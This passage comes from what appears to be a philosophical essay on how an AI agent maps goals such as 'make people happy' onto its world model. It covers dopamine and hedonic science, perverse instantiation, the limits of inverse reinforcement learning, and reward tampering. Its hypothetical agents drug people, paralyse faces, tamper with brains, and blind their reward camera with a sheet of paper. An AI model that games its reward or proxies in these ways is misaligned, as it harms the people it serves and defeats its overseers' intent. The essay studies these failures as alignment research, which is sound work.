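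As with Dretske's rat, this leaves the long disjunction of patterns as a possible content. Schulte excludes it by requiring the content to be the most natural, meaning the least disjunctive, of the normal causes. If two causes are equally natural, the content is the nearer one, so the toad represents the insect's redness and not its potassium.

Garson objects that the preference for natural causes is ad hoc because it gives the right answer but follows from no deeper principle. Lewis's preference for less miscellaneous classes, which he applied to the meanings of words, could supply one. Garson's other main objection, which is harder to answer, is that the argument for constancy mechanisms works equally well for any process that turns many different stimuli into one response, including one that combines sight and sound, and that Schulte gave no reason for the narrower requirement. Schulte's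 theory covers only perception, which may explain the restriction, but Garson thinks a more general theory would be better.

Another of Dretske's examples, a worm that detects light through a patch of cells under its skin, distinguishes the theories more clearly than the frog does. Suppose the worm crawls away from light because sunlit ground would dry it out, and that nothing in its body corrects for changes in the stimulus.

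| Theory | What the frog's firing represents | What the worm's signal represents |
|---|---|---|
| Dretske | The object, if the frog can learn new signs of it | No definite answer |
| Millikan | Frog food | Ground where the worm would dry out |
| Neander | A small, dark, moving thing | Light, not the change in the worm's cells |
| Schulte | A small, dark, moving thing, if a constancy mechanism produces the firing | Nothing at a distance |

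On the two theories that rely on many stimuli producing one response, the worm's signal has no definite distant content. Millikan and Neander can give it such content because they look beyond the worm's present responses to what those responses did for its ancestors. They disagree about how distant the content is, because Millikan asks what made the response useful and Neander asks what the cells can detect.

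One could also deny that such a simple detector represents anything, in which case the question of whether it stands for the object or the stimulus would not arise. In *Strong Liberal Representationalism*, Artiga argues that many such detectors do represent, partly because giving them content helps explain what the organism does and allows for cases in which it goes wrong.

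## Happiness identified with dopamine

The proxies for the goal "make people happy" are in the people themselves, whereas the nearest proxies for a goal about flies are an image on a retina and the firing of cells behind it. Happy people tend to smile, talk cheerfully and have certain brain cells active. An agent that learns neuroscience must work out which item in its new ontology the word "happy" refers to. *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* (Pärnpuu, 2016) describes a system that is told to make humans happy and puts all of them on a continuous dopamine drip.

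Dopamine is a molecule that some brain cells use to signal to others. Dopamine in the blood barely enters the brain, so a drip would do little to raise dopamine levels there. Doctors use dopamine drips to raise patients' blood pressure. An agent whose goal was to increase dopamine in people's brains would need electrodes or a drug that can enter the brain.

### Three targets and what they cost

Suppose the agent's new ontology contains atoms, cells and the connections between cells. It could translate "happiness" as any of these:

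- the amount of dopamine in a person's brain;
- whatever brain state plays the part of happiness in thought and behaviour, which means that things like good news and company cause it, and that it causes people to smile, to carry on with what they are doing and to believe that they are happy;
- how well the person's life goes, including whether they have friends, whether those friends are sincere and whether they achieve what they set out to do.

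Dopamine has by far the shortest description. In one standard chemical notation, the molecule takes 17 characters, or about 120 bits. The goal must also mention human brains, since otherwise the agent could meet it by filling tanks with dopamine, and "human" needs a long definition. Tomasik (2014), in an essay on agents that fake their own rewards, points out that distinguishing humans from inanimate matter takes many common-sense principles, which somebody has to program or teach. But all three targets mention people, so this extra length does not change their order.

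Describing a mental state's role takes longer because mental states affect one another. Happiness makes people hopeful, and hope changes what they attempt, so a description of happiness must also cover the states it interacts with. The description could be a table that gives the next state for every combination of present state and sensory input. With only 100 states and 100 kinds of input, the table has 10,000 entries. Naming one state out of 100 takes about 7 bits, so the table takes about 70,000 bits, not counting any description of behaviour. Regularities in the table would shorten it, though hardly to 120 bits.

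Nobody has written down the third target. It would probably include the second, since how people feel is part of how their lives go, and much of the rest would differ from person to person.

| Target | Cost beyond "human" | A case it gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Dopamine | About 120 bits | A gambler who craves the next bet and enjoys none of them |
| The state that plays happiness's role | Tens of thousands of bits | A woman who is cheerful only because everyone lies to her |
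| How a life goes | Unknown, and probably the largest | A successful, well-loved man with severe depression |

The last two cases depend on what the speaker meant by "happy". Someone who meant a mood would count the deceived woman as happy, as the second target does, but someone who meant a good life would not. The gambler is misclassified under either meaning.

### Why anyone would equate a feeling with a brain state

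A serious argument supports the idea that happiness is something in the brain. In *Sensations and brain processes*, Smart (1959) argued, mainly on the basis of Occam's razor, that a sensation such as pain is itself a brain process. Science seemed to be explaining everything else by physical parts and their arrangement. If sensations were something extra, basic laws of nature would have to connect them to configurations of perhaps billions of neurons, and Smart could not believe in such laws.

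His model was lightning, which is an electrical discharge and not a separate thing that accompanies one. People talked about lightning for centuries without knowing about electricity, just as they can talk about their aches without knowing about neurons.

This argument does not favour dopamine over any other brain process. Smart thought that experiments should decide whether sensations are processes in the brain, the heart or the liver. He used simplicity only to choose between the view that sensations are physical processes and the view that they are something extra that physical processes produce, because no experiment could separate the two. Occam's razor therefore gives us a reason to think happiness is some physical process, but no reason to expect that process to have a short description.

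Identifying happiness with a brain state N can simplify a theory by removing questions, even if it doesn't shorten the mapping. "Happiness is N" and "happiness always accompanies N" take about the same number of bits. In *The nature of mental states* (1975, first published in 1967), Putnam explained what we gain from the identity even if both sentences lead to the same predictions. The identity removes two questions that the second sentence leaves open: what happiness is, if it isn't N, and what makes the two go together.

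Smart also had to explain how people can report a brain process without knowing that it is one. He suggested that someone who reports an orange after-image means roughly that something is going on in them like what goes on when they really see an orange. A similar formula for happiness would be "what goes on in people when they get good news". This is short and mentions no chemistry, but it doesn't specify how the process must be similar. Good news can bring a burst of dopamine, a faster pulse and raised eyebrows as well as a pleasant feeling. Smart admitted that his reply depended on people being able to report that two things are alike without being able to say how, and he was not sure that they can. An agent that uses the formula to find happiness in a brain has to choose which similarity counts.

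Lewis (1966), in *An Argument for the Identity Theory*, argued from two premises, without relying on economy. The first is that an experience is defined by its causal role, meaning its typical causes and effects. The second is that physical events have only physical explanations. Since experiences cause physical events, such as wincing, whatever plays the role of an experience must itself be physical, and a neural state is the only plausible candidate.

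Lewis compared this to a combination lock on a bicycle chain. We know that being unlocked is the state that results from setting the right combination and that lets the lock open when someone pulls gently. If we take the lock apart, we may find that setting the combination lines up the slots in a row of discs, and that the lined-up slots let the lock open. Being unlocked, for this lock, is therefore having the slots lined up.

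Because experiences cause one another, Lewis matched them to brain states as a group, so that the brain states have the same pattern of causes and effects as the experiences. De Blanc's criterion matches the states of two models in much the same way. Lewis also required an experience's role to consist of causes and effects, not "mere accompaniments". By this method, dopamine is happiness only if it has the same causes and effects as happiness. An agent using the method needs the long description of the role first, and gets a short name for the brain state only after it has found what plays that role.

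### Identity and correlation

If happiness is N, then an agent that produces more N in people makes them happier, and nothing has gone wrong. Similarly, raising the average kinetic energy of the air molecules in a room warms the air, because the temperature of a gas is the average kinetic energy of its molecules. Holding a match under the thermostat produces a high reading but leaves the room cold, because the reading is only correlated with the room's temperature. Smart's example of a correlation was the one between burglars and footprints, and making more footprints does not produce more burglars.

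The dopamine failure requires that the agent treat a correlation as an identity and that the correlation can break. Suppose that happiness is something beyond N, but a strict law connects them, so that neither ever occurs without the other, whatever anyone does to the brain. Producing N would then still produce happiness. Treating the two as identical is therefore a problem for the goal only if something the agent might do could separate them.

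Experiments can therefore help with the choice of target, even if they can't settle the dispute between Smart and the dualists. A single case of N without happiness, or of happiness without N, would show that the two are different. But finding them together, however often, doesn't prove that they are the same, because an untried intervention might separate them.

### The octopus

Putnam accepted that pain could turn out to be a brain state, just as temperature turned out to be molecular energy, but he thought this very unlikely. Octopuses certainly feel pain, he wrote, and so do mammals and reptiles. If pain is a single physical and chemical state, all of these animals must be able to have that state, and any possible creature that has it must be able to feel pain. The theory that psychological states are brain states must hold for all of them, so it would be false if even one, such as hunger,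 had different physical bases in mammals and octopuses. A defender could call "one basis or the other" a single state, but Putnam thought this did not deserve to be taken seriously.

Philosophers use the term *multiple realisation* for one mental state having several physical bases. Putnam proposed that pain is a functional state, which depends on how an organism's inner states lead to one another and to behaviour, rather than on what the organism is made of. In principle, an octopus or a robot could have the same functional state.

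Lewis replied in 1969 that identities hold within a domain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* recounts his comparison with a lottery. "There is only one winning number", "the winning number is 03" and "the winning number is 61" seem to conflict until we add that the last two are about different weeks. Similarly, pain may be one state in humans and another in molluscs. Physics also has domain-specific identities. Temperature is average molecular kinetic energy in a gas, but something slightly different in a solid, whose molecules can only vibrate in place. A vacuum can also have a temperature, although it contains no molecules.

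For the goal "make people happy", an identity between happiness and dopamine would not have to cover dogs, but it might not hold for every human brain either. Brains change with injury, learning and age, and some philosophers have argued that one person may have the same mental state through different neural states at different times. An agent could also change people's brains, such as by adding implants, and an identity discovered in unaltered brains might then no longer hold. Pärnpuu concludes that simple translation rules fail in cases of multiple realisation, and that an agent may need to understand the theory behind the concepts.

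Other philosophers doubt that multiple realisation is so common. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes an experiment in which researchers rerouted ferrets' optic nerves to the part of the brain that normally handles hearing. The ferrets could still see, which looks like one ability with two physical bases, but they saw much less well than normal ferrets, and their hearing area had developed some of the anatomy of a normal visual area. Defenders of the identity theory also point out that neuroscientists routinely assume that brain mechanisms are similar across species. Much of what researchers know about dopamine and pleasure comes from rats and mice, so it depends on that assumption.

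### Wanting without liking

In 1954 James Olds and Peter Milner, at McGill University, reported that rats would work for electrical stimulation of their brains. They implanted electrodes and put each rat in a box with a lever that switched on a brief current. Rats with electrodes in the septal area, a region near the front of the brain, spent at least three-quarters of the time pressing the lever. When the experimenters cut the current, the rats soon stopped pressing. One rat pressed the lever more than 7,500 times in 12 hours.

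Other researchers found that stimulating many of the most effective sites activated dopamine cells, and that drugs that block dopamine made rats stop working for food. Roy Wise proposed that the drugs took the pleasure out of the food, and dopamine became known as the brain's pleasure chemical. But a rat may press a lever thousands of times because it is driven to, without enjoying the result.

Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson distinguished the drive to get a reward, which they called "wanting", from the pleasure of having it, which they called "liking". They measured wanting by how much an animal eats or how hard it works for a reward, and liking by its facial reactions. Both rats and human babies lick their lips and stick out their tongues at a sweet taste and gape at a bitter one.

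Berridge and Robinson then used a toxin to kill dopamine cells in rats, and reported in 1998 that some of the rats lost up to 99% of the dopamine in the brain areas that matter most for reward. The rats stopped eating and would have starved without tube feeding. Yet they reacted to sugar water placed in their mouths as positively as normal rats did. They could also learn new dislikes, reacting with disgust to a sweet taste after it had been followed by illness.

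In 2003, Susana Peciña and colleagues, including Berridge, tested mutant mice with about 70% more dopamine than usual between their brain cells. The mice ate more and ran to a sweet reward with fewer pauses, but their faces showed no extra enjoyment when they tasted it.

There is less evidence from people, and it is more mixed. In 2005 Marco Leyton and colleagues gave cocaine users a drink that lowered their dopamine. The drink reduced their craving for cocaine but not the high they got from it. But in 2019 Laura Ferreri and colleagues gave volunteers a drug that increases dopamine, a drug that blocks it, or a placebo, on separate days. The volunteers reported more pleasure from music after the first drug and less after the second. Dopamine may therefore affect some human pleasures, although this would not make it the same thing as pleasure.

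In a 2016 review, Berridge and Robinson attribute wanting to large, robust brain systems that include dopamine, and liking to smaller, more fragile systems that do not depend on dopamine. David Nguyen, Erin Naffziger and Berridge take the same view in a 2021 review. Both reviews come from the group that did much of the original research, most of which used sweet tastes. Still, even Wise gave up the idea that the amount of pleasure depends on the amount of dopamine.

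Short bursts of dopamine fit happiness no better than the overall level does. As Laurent (2008), in *The Emergence of Saliency and Novelty Responses from Reinforcement Learning Principles*, explains, these bursts signal the difference between the reward an animal predicted and the reward it got, along with other things. Kakade and Dayan, in *Dopamine Bonuses*, suggest that they also carry a bonus for exploring, which would explain why the cells respond to some stimuli that bring no reward. (The philosopher Patrick Butlin has considered a different target for AI, the reward function against which the brain measures such errors.)

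Suppose an agent tries to maximise these errors, and a person's prediction starts at 0 and moves halfway towards each day's reward. A reward of 8 every day then produces errors of 8, 4, 2 and 1 over the first four days. The agent could keep the error at 8 by giving rewards of 8, 12, 16 and 20 and increasing them for ever, but it would be easier to make the person forget the previous day's reward. A good day that went exactly as the person expected would produce no error, so the agent would give it no value.

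### The candidates that remain

The experiments exclude dopamine by separating it from pleasure, but they do not separate pleasure from everything else in the brain. In 2005 Peciña and Berridge injected tiny amounts of an opioid drug into different parts of rats' nucleus accumbens, an area deep in the front of the brain. In one spot of about a cubic millimetre, the drug greatly increased the rats' positive reactions to sugar. In the rest of the area they tested, it made rats eat more without making them like the taste more. Researchers call such spots hedonic hotspots and have since found others.

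| What experimenters changed | Wanting | Liking |
|---|---|---|
| Destroyed dopamine cells | Collapsed | Unchanged |
| Raised dopamine | Rose | Did not rise |
| Gave an opioid inside the hotspot | Rose | Rose |
| Gave an opioid elsewhere in the same area | Rose | Did not rise |

An agent with these results would drop dopamine and could move on to "opioid activity in the hotspots". This translation is better, and may be close to right for the pleasure of a sweet taste, but it could still fail tests that nobody has run. For example, nobody knows whether a hotspot kept alive in a laboratory dish would feel anything when given an opioid drug. Under a target that names only the tissue and the chemical, that hotspot would count as happy, and maintaining it would take far fewer resources than looking after a person.

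Lip-licking, the measure of liking, is a proxy for pleasure. Rats and human infants who lack most of the upper brain still lick their lips at sweet tastes, so the reaction can occur without the hotspots and perhaps without any feeling. Berridge defends the measure on the grounds that in intact animals the reaction depends on more than sweetness. It weakens when the rat is full and turns to disgust after the taste has made the rat ill, as pleasure would. That makes it a good measure in a laboratory where nobody is trying to produce the reaction for its own sake, but an agent rewarded for lip-licking could stimulate the muscles directly.

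### Smiling faces

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed much the same problem in AI. He used the name "perverse instantiation" for meeting a goal in a way that satisfies its wording but defeats the programmers' intentions. A powerful AI might paralyse our faces into permanent grins if told to make us smile, or put electrodes in the pleasure centres of our brains if told to make us happy. Bostrom added that the AI might understand that its programmers had meant something else, but its goal would still be the one they wrote.

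In 2001, the computer scientist Bill Hibbard published a proposal in which simple machines would first learn to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then build the result into more intelligent machines as the source of their rewards. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher on AI risk, criticised this plan in a draft book chapter, asking whether such a machine would end up filling the galaxy with tiny molecular pictures of smiling faces.

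In *Re: Two draft papers* (2006), a message to several mailing lists, Hibbard replied that anyone able to build a superintelligence could also build a recogniser that such pictures would not fool. In *Reply to AIRisk* (2006), he called Yudkowsky's assumptions contradictory because the AI was supposed to be intelligent enough to control the galaxy but not intelligent enough to tell a tiny picture from a human face.

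Yudkowsky (2006) replied that more intelligence would not help. His chapter had told the story, possibly a legend, of an army neural network meant to detect tanks in photographs. The network learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones instead, because all the photographs of tanks were taken on cloudy days. A network the size of a galaxy, trained on the same photographs, could have learned the same thing. The result looks stupid only to someone who already knows what the programmers wanted. While Hibbard's machine was weak, it could not make molecular faces, so nobody would have taught it that they don't count. Once it could make them, a vast number of tiny smiles would outweigh a few frowning humans.

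The machine in the smiley-face example makes two errors. It counts a picture as a smile, and a smile as happiness. Hibbard was right that a capable system can tell a picture from a face. A current language model, asked whether covering the galaxy with molecular smiley faces would make people happy, will answer no. But a system's ability to make a distinction doesn't settle whether its goal depends on that distinction. Even a perfect smile recogniser would still make the second error, giving Bostrom's paralysed faces the highest score.

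Hibbard had already revised the proposal in 2004. In the new version, the machine would keep learning to recognise humans and their happiness, and the humans it currently recognised would reinforce this learning by agreeing with it. This is a relevant difference, since people could object to a mistake that nobody had foreseen, although Yudkowsky did not think it was relevant. But the machine's actions also affect who agrees and whom it recognises as human. If it came to recognise something as human that always agreed, its agreement would reinforce the error.

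### If only the feeling matters

A hedonist thinks that pleasure is the only thing good in itself. If electrodes produced real pleasure, a hedonist would not see the outcome as perverse, because the agent would have found the intended mapping. The goal would still be directed at the world, specifically at brains, since other people's feelings are outside the agent's inputs. Tomasik describes the rival view, preference utilitarianism, as giving weight to everything a person wants, including things unrelated to that person's own experience.

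The two views disagree about Robert Nozick's experience machine. In Tomasik's version, the machine would make you believe that you, your family and the world were perfectly happy when they were not. To explain why people refuse it, Tomasik gives an example in which you weight your own happiness at 1, that of each of your two children and your brother at 0.5, your spouse's at 0.3 and your best friend's at 0.1. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the machine would raise your happiness by 5 points and that your absence would lower each of the others' by 3. The others' weights add up to 1.9, so you would gain 5 and lose 5.7, and by your present values you should stay out. Once inside, you would have no regrets, because you would believe that everyone was fine.

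People's reluctance to plug into Nozick's experience machine may partly reflect a preference for the life they already have, which would weaken it as the evidence against hedonism that many people take it to be. In 2010 the philosopher Felipe De Brigard reversed the question, asking students to imagine learning that they were already in such a machine and to say whether they would want to leave. Of those told nothing about their real lives, 46% chose to stay, compared with 87% of those told that they were really prisoners. If contact with reality mattered to people as much as Nozick's case suggests, more of them should have wanted to leave.

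Hedonists still have to find the right brain state, and a mistake would be worse by their standards than by anyone else's. If an agent raised everyone's dopamine and people wanted things intensely but enjoyed none of them, the world would contain nothing good on the hedonist's view. Someone who also values friendship and knowledge might still find some good in it.

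## Reading a person's goals off their behaviour

An agent told to make people happy could watch what they do and work out what they want, instead of defining happiness. Researchers call this inverse reinforcement learning. The agent infers a reward function, which scores actions, from the behaviour it observes. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent is given the reward function and looks for behaviour that scores well.

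Some of the resulting ambiguity is harmless. For example, doubling every reward doesn't change which choices are best. If a person always chose perfectly, an agent could resolve much of the remaining ambiguity by watching them in many different environments. But people make mistakes and often repeat them. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that if nothing is known about how a person errs, no amount of watching reveals their goal. They also argued that preferring simple explanations does not help.

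### One behaviour, many goals

A policy π gives the action a person takes in each situation. Armstrong and Mindermann explain it with two parts: a reward function R, which gives a number to each action in each situation, and a planner p, which turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the person's skill, biases and blunders. A pair (p, R) is *compatible* with the policy if p(R) = π. Armstrong and Mindermann assume the agent knows the whole policy, including what the person would do in situations that never arise, so it has nothing left to observe.

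Their no-free-lunch theorem states that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. The proof is one line, because a planner can return that policy whatever the reward function is. Behaviour alone therefore can't rule out any reward function. This matters because Everitt and colleagues showed, in work on corrupted rewards, that whatever an agent does, there is some reward function under which its shortfall from the best result is at least half the largest possible.

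Here is a small example that is not in the paper. A man resolves every morning not to eat cake, and eats it every evening. The cake gives him pleasure worth 1 at once and costs him 3 in health the next day, but he counts anything that isn't immediate at a quarter of its value. In the morning, both effects are in the future, so the cake is worth (1 − 3)/4 = −0.5 to him and he resolves not to eat it. In the evening, only the health cost is in the future, so the cake is worth 1 − 3/4 = 0.25 and he eats it. This is a sensible explanation, but four others fit equally well:

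| Pair | Planner | Reward function | What an agent with that reward function would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible | Counts later effects at a quarter | 1 for the taste, −3 for the harm | Keep cake out of the house |
| Hard-coded | Resolves, then eats, whatever the rewards | 0 for everything | Nothing in particular |
| Always right | Picks the highest immediate reward | 1 for resolving, 1 for eating, 0 otherwise | Encourage the resolution, then serve cake |
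| Always wrong | Picks the lowest immediate reward | −1 for resolving, −1 for eating, 0 otherwise | Prevent both |
| Flipped | The sensible planner, but working against its rewards | −1 for the taste, 3 for the harm | Feed him as much cake as possible |

The "always wrong" pair happens to produce good advice about eating the cake, but if it were applied to the rest of the man's life, it would also penalise him for looking before he crosses the road.

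### Why the bad pairs are short

Armstrong and Mindermann call the hard-coded, always-right and always-wrong pairs degenerate. These are almost as short as the shortest compatible pair, because they can be built from it. Applying that pair's planner to its reward function produces the policy, and a few more instructions turn the policy into a degenerate pair, such as "ignore the rewards and do this" or "give a reward of 1 for doing this". If the shortest pair takes 1,000,000 bits and the extra instructions take 100, no degenerate pair is longer than 1,000,100 bits. The flipped pair differs from the sensible one by two minus signs, so those two are also about equally long. This assumes a programming language in which such steps are short, which the paper calls a reasonable language.

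Other measures of simplicity don't remove the problem. Counting computing time doesn't exclude the hard-coded pair, since it runs about as fast as the policy itself. Limiting only the length of the reward function doesn't exclude that pair either, because its reward function is empty, and limiting only the planner leaves the always-right pair, which has a tiny planner. Requiring the two parts to be of similar length would exclude all three pairs, but one could still build a pair that hard-codes the behaviour in some situations and rewards the observed behaviour in the others.

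The sensible pair is clearly longer in the cake example, because two yes-or-no choices fit in 2 bits, but none of this shows that it is longer for a real person. A real person's policy covers a vast number of situations, and a single rule about discounting later effects might also explain the man's smoking, savings and missed deadlines. The sensible pair could then be shorter than a list of what he does, just as "a snake" became shorter than a list of stimuli in Dretske's argument.

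Armstrong and Mindermann conjectured that the sensible pair would still be longer than the shortest one. They could not prove this without a formal definition of "sensible", but they gave three arguments for it. First, a sensible pair has to contain the exact size of every bias. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Second, people disagree about which choices are rational, and sometimes change their minds, so a sensible pair includes decisions that the behaviour does not settle. Third, philosophers and economists have searched for a simple way to separate goals from mistakes and have not found one.

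### Would the same argument defeat physics?

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher on AI risk, replied that this argument proves too much, because it would apply equally to physics. Physicists explain the history of the universe, E, by initial conditions C and laws L, so that L(C) = E. Degenerate pairs also produce E, such as empty initial conditions with the law "E happens", or E itself as the initial conditions with laws that do nothing. The true laws are complicated too, and physicists have not finished finding them. Yet many people are confident that Occam's razor is enough to find them in principle.

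Kokotajlo also pointed out that a sensible pair can be very long and still be the shortest way to generate the behaviour. In that case, each degenerate pair would consist of the sensible pair plus some extra instructions, and a search for the shortest pair would find the sensible one first. Under the usual simplicity prior, each extra bit halves a hypothesis's probability, so a pair that is only 10 bits shorter is about 1,000 times as probable.

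Armstrong answered that physicists are trying to predict events. This corresponds to predicting what a person will do, and any compatible pair does that. With unlimited data and computing power, physicists could finish their task, but someone who knew a person's whole policy would still have to decide which parts reflected the person's goals and which were errors. Kokotajlo replied that physicists also need to separate laws from conditions, to work out what would have happened if things had been different. If the only law is "E happens", posting nuclear launch codes on the internet would have changed nothing.

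Armstrong gave a better answer, based on biases. From a sensible pair, we can calculate how far the person falls short of their goals in each situation, and this shortfall varies in complicated ways. For a degenerate pair, it is the same everywhere. The sensible pair must therefore contain enough information to generate both the behaviour and the biases. This makes it longer than the shortest program for the behaviour, unless the biases can be calculated from the behaviour in a simple way. Armstrong took the failure to find such a way as evidence that none exists.

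Both sides accept that the degenerate pairs are nearly as short as any other pair. Their dispute depends on whether the sensible pair is longer than the shortest program for the behaviour, and neither side has proved its case. Kokotajlo is right that the paper's three arguments do not establish that it is longer, since the first and third show only that the sensible pair is long or hard to find.

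An agent that adopted the flipped pair would work against the person it was meant to help. Kokotajlo objected that anyone can add minus signs that cancel out to any theory, and that this doesn't make Occam's razor useless elsewhere. But a physicist who adopted such a theory would still make the right predictions, so the comparison doesn't remove the problem for the agent. Kokotajlo also suspected that simplicity is not enough, because a good theory of the brain will probably have many parts, and people will have to debate which ones an agent should serve and which it should try to improve on.

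### The reward function that trains the brain

An agent might identify a person's goals by looking inside the person. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice has a very strong poker hand and calls Bob's confident bet. She may want the money and be judging her chances from the cards, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and be taking his confidence as a sign that he will. Her choice is the same in both cases, but her reasoning differs. To follow that reasoning, the agent has to know which of her brain states represent the cards and which represent Bob's behaviour, so it needs an ontology mapping for her brain.

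Many neuroscientists describe the brain as learning from rewards, so one possible short cut is to treat the reward function that trains a person's brain as their real goal. *AI Alignment and Human Reward* (Butlin, 2021) assesses this idea, defining a person's reward function as their innate disposition to treat stimuli as having value for the purpose of learning. Food, sex and some social contact have positive values, while injury and illness have negative ones. Ice cream, books and particular friends are not rewards in this sense, because people have to learn to value them.

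Butlin's test is whether a life that scored highly would be good for the person living it, and there are reasons to think it would be. If the rewards of company require real friendships, a high-scoring life would contain good relationships, plenty of food and little physical suffering. It might also include knowledge and achievement, since some researchers think that making progress in learning is itself rewarding.

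Butlin also gives three reasons for pessimism:

- In the standard theory, reward is an input to the learner. The brain produces its own reward signals, so the learner is arguably a system inside the brain, and electrodes could give it a high-reward life.
- If reward is pleasure, a life in Nozick's experience machine would score highly too. This doesn't follow if pleasure is only a signal of reward or one kind of reward. (The evidence that wanting and liking can come apart makes a simple identity harder to defend.)
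- People seem to have several learning systems, which may use different reward functions, and the theory may not describe human learning well enough for people to have a reward function at all.

Watching behaviour might not reveal this reward function. De Font-Reaulx (2025) points out in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* that people value many things only for what they lead to. An agent that sees Miriam get a flu vaccine might conclude that she finds being vaccinated rewarding, when she only wants to avoid the flu. If having the flu is worth −10 to her and she thinks the vaccine cuts her risk from 20% to 5%, being vaccinated is worth 0.15 × 10 = 1.5, but it would be worth nothing if she were already immune.

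The brain's reward signal is a neural correlate, which is a kind of sensory proxy. It usually accompanies things that are good for people, and an agent could raise it by tampering with the brain. The degenerate pairs don't involve a proxy of this kind. An empty reward function refers to nothing, and a reward for doing whatever the man does depends on his actions rather than on a measurement. These pairs show that a short description can fail to pick out a person's goal, but they give no particular reason to expect it to pick out a sensor or a brain chemical instead.

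### Assumptions that would select a sensible pair

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested three assumptions on simulated people moving around small grids. The first is that a person plans in the same way in similar tasks. This prevents the agent from inventing a new planner for each task, but it doesn't exclude the flipped pair, in which both the planner and the reward are reversed. They therefore added a second assumption, either that people plan nearly optimally or that the agent knows the true rewards in some tasks.

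To apply the near-optimality assumption, the researchers first trained a neural network to imitate a perfect planner, then adjusted the network and the rewards together to fit the simulated person's behaviour. An agent using the inferred rewards earned about 86% of the available reward on average. Without the initial training, it earned about 3%, even though this version predicted behaviour better. For a simulated person who planned perfectly, the version without the initial training predicted about 72% of moves on new grids, compared with about 64% for the version with it.

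Assuming that people choose well fails where they reliably choose badly. The man in the cake example eats the cake every evening, so an agent that assumes he usually makes the best choice will conclude that he is better off eating it. A common version of the assumption, Boltzmann rationality, allows for random mistakes by supposing that people choose better actions more often. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) cites a proof that, even with unlimited data, assuming Boltzmann rationality leads to the right actions only if the person chooses the best action more often than any other.

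Schwarzer and colleagues instead trained a system on examples of behaviour paired with the true rewards. In one test, simulated robot arms only reached towards the place where an object should go and never picked it up. Robots trained on the rewards inferred from these gestures closed about 82% of the distance to the goal, compared with 90% for robots trained on the true rewards. The method needs no theory of how people err, but later behaviour must be of the same kind as the examples, and gaps in the data sometimes produced rewards that a robot could exploit. Somebody also has to supply the true rewards. That is easy for a robot moving a block, but in the man's case it would mean already knowing whether he is better off without cake, which is what the agent was trying to find out.

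Another option is to assume a specific bias, for instance that resolutions made in advance reveal people's goals better than choices made under temptation. This selects the sensible pair in the cake example, but it would be wrong if the man made his resolutions only to please his doctor. Shah and colleagues describe a student who underestimates how long a paper will take, works late into the night and misses the deadline. An agent that explains this by temptation might infer that the student enjoys writing all night, and delete the draft so that the student can write it again.

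The man could tell the agent that he regrets the cake. But his words are also behaviour, and the agent has to assume he means them.

In a discussion of Armstrong's *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…*, one reader proposed looking for a simple reward function with an effective planner, then noticed that this tends to pick out intermediate goals. An agent might decide that someone who works for money to support a family only wants money. Another reader thought a few obvious tests would eliminate most harmful reward functions. For example, a man who picks up a knife and makes a sandwich presumably did not want to stab himself. Armstrong replied that so many bad reward functions would pass such tests that adding enough tests to exclude them would amount to writing the right reward function by hand.

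People often agree when they judge one another's goals and mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observation alone. An agent could try to adopt those assumptions, but it would need a way to choose between them where people disagree.

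## The number on the box: is reward the message or what it reports?

We can also tell an agent how well it is doing by sending it rewards, instead of leaving it to infer our goals from what we do. The agent then has to work out what the rewards represent. In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue that if we send a large reward to show that something in the world has pleased us, the agent may conclude that sending the reward is what pleased us, and nothing it could observe would refute that.

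Michael Cohen explained the argument with a thought experiment on the podcast Hear This Idea, in the episode *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. A magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that always correctly measures how good the world is, as a fraction of how good it could be. This removes the usual worry that people can't measure what they care about. A camera points at the display, and a computer reads the digits in the image and passes the number to the agent as its reward. The agent has to learn how its actions affect the number.

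An interviewer asked why people couldn't just tell the agent to make the world better. Cohen replied that nobody has a convincing way to turn that instruction into a program that chooses actions as intended. Language models now follow written instructions well, but developers train them to do so partly by rewarding good answers, so the same question arises about those rewards.

Two hypotheses fit everything the agent has seen:

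- **Distal:** the reward is the number that the box displays.
- **Proximal:** the reward is the number that the camera sees.

Cohen took the names from the philosophical problem of whether a frog's brain represents the fly or the image on its retina. Other hypotheses place the reward further along the chain, for example in the number in the wire behind the camera. All the hypotheses make the same predictions as long as nothing interferes with the equipment. The intended mapping puts the agent's goal on the box, and the proxy mapping puts it on the camera.

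### The test with a sheet of paper

The agent can test the two hypotheses by holding a sheet of paper with a different number on it between the box and the camera. If the box shows 0.5 and the paper shows 1, the distal hypothesis predicts a reward of 0.5 and the proximal one predicts 1. The reward will be 1, because the computer calculates it from the camera's image.

Every other experiment of this kind will come out the same way. The reward stays the same if the agent changes the display but keeps the camera's view fixed, and it changes if the agent alters the camera's view but leaves the display alone. More experience therefore can't save the distal hypothesis, which is false as an account of where the reward comes from. It fits the evidence only as long as the agent never separates what the display shows from what the camera sees.

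A preference for simple hypotheses can favour the box at first. Under the usual simplicity prior, a hypothesis that is d bits shorter than its rival starts out 2 to the power d times as probable:

| Lead of the distal hypothesis | Odds in its favour | Chance that the proximal one is right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 bit | 2 to 1 | 1 in 3 |
| 10 bits | 1,024 to 1 | About 1 in 1,000 |
| 30 bits | About a billion to 1 | About 1 in a billion |

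If the equipment never makes mistakes, one test with the paper removes the whole lead, however large, because the result has zero probability under the distal hypothesis. If the program instead misreads 0.5 as 1 once per 1,000 readings, a reward of 1 is about 1,000 times as probable under the proximal hypothesis, so each test removes about 10 bits. A lead of 40 bits would take five tests to overturn.

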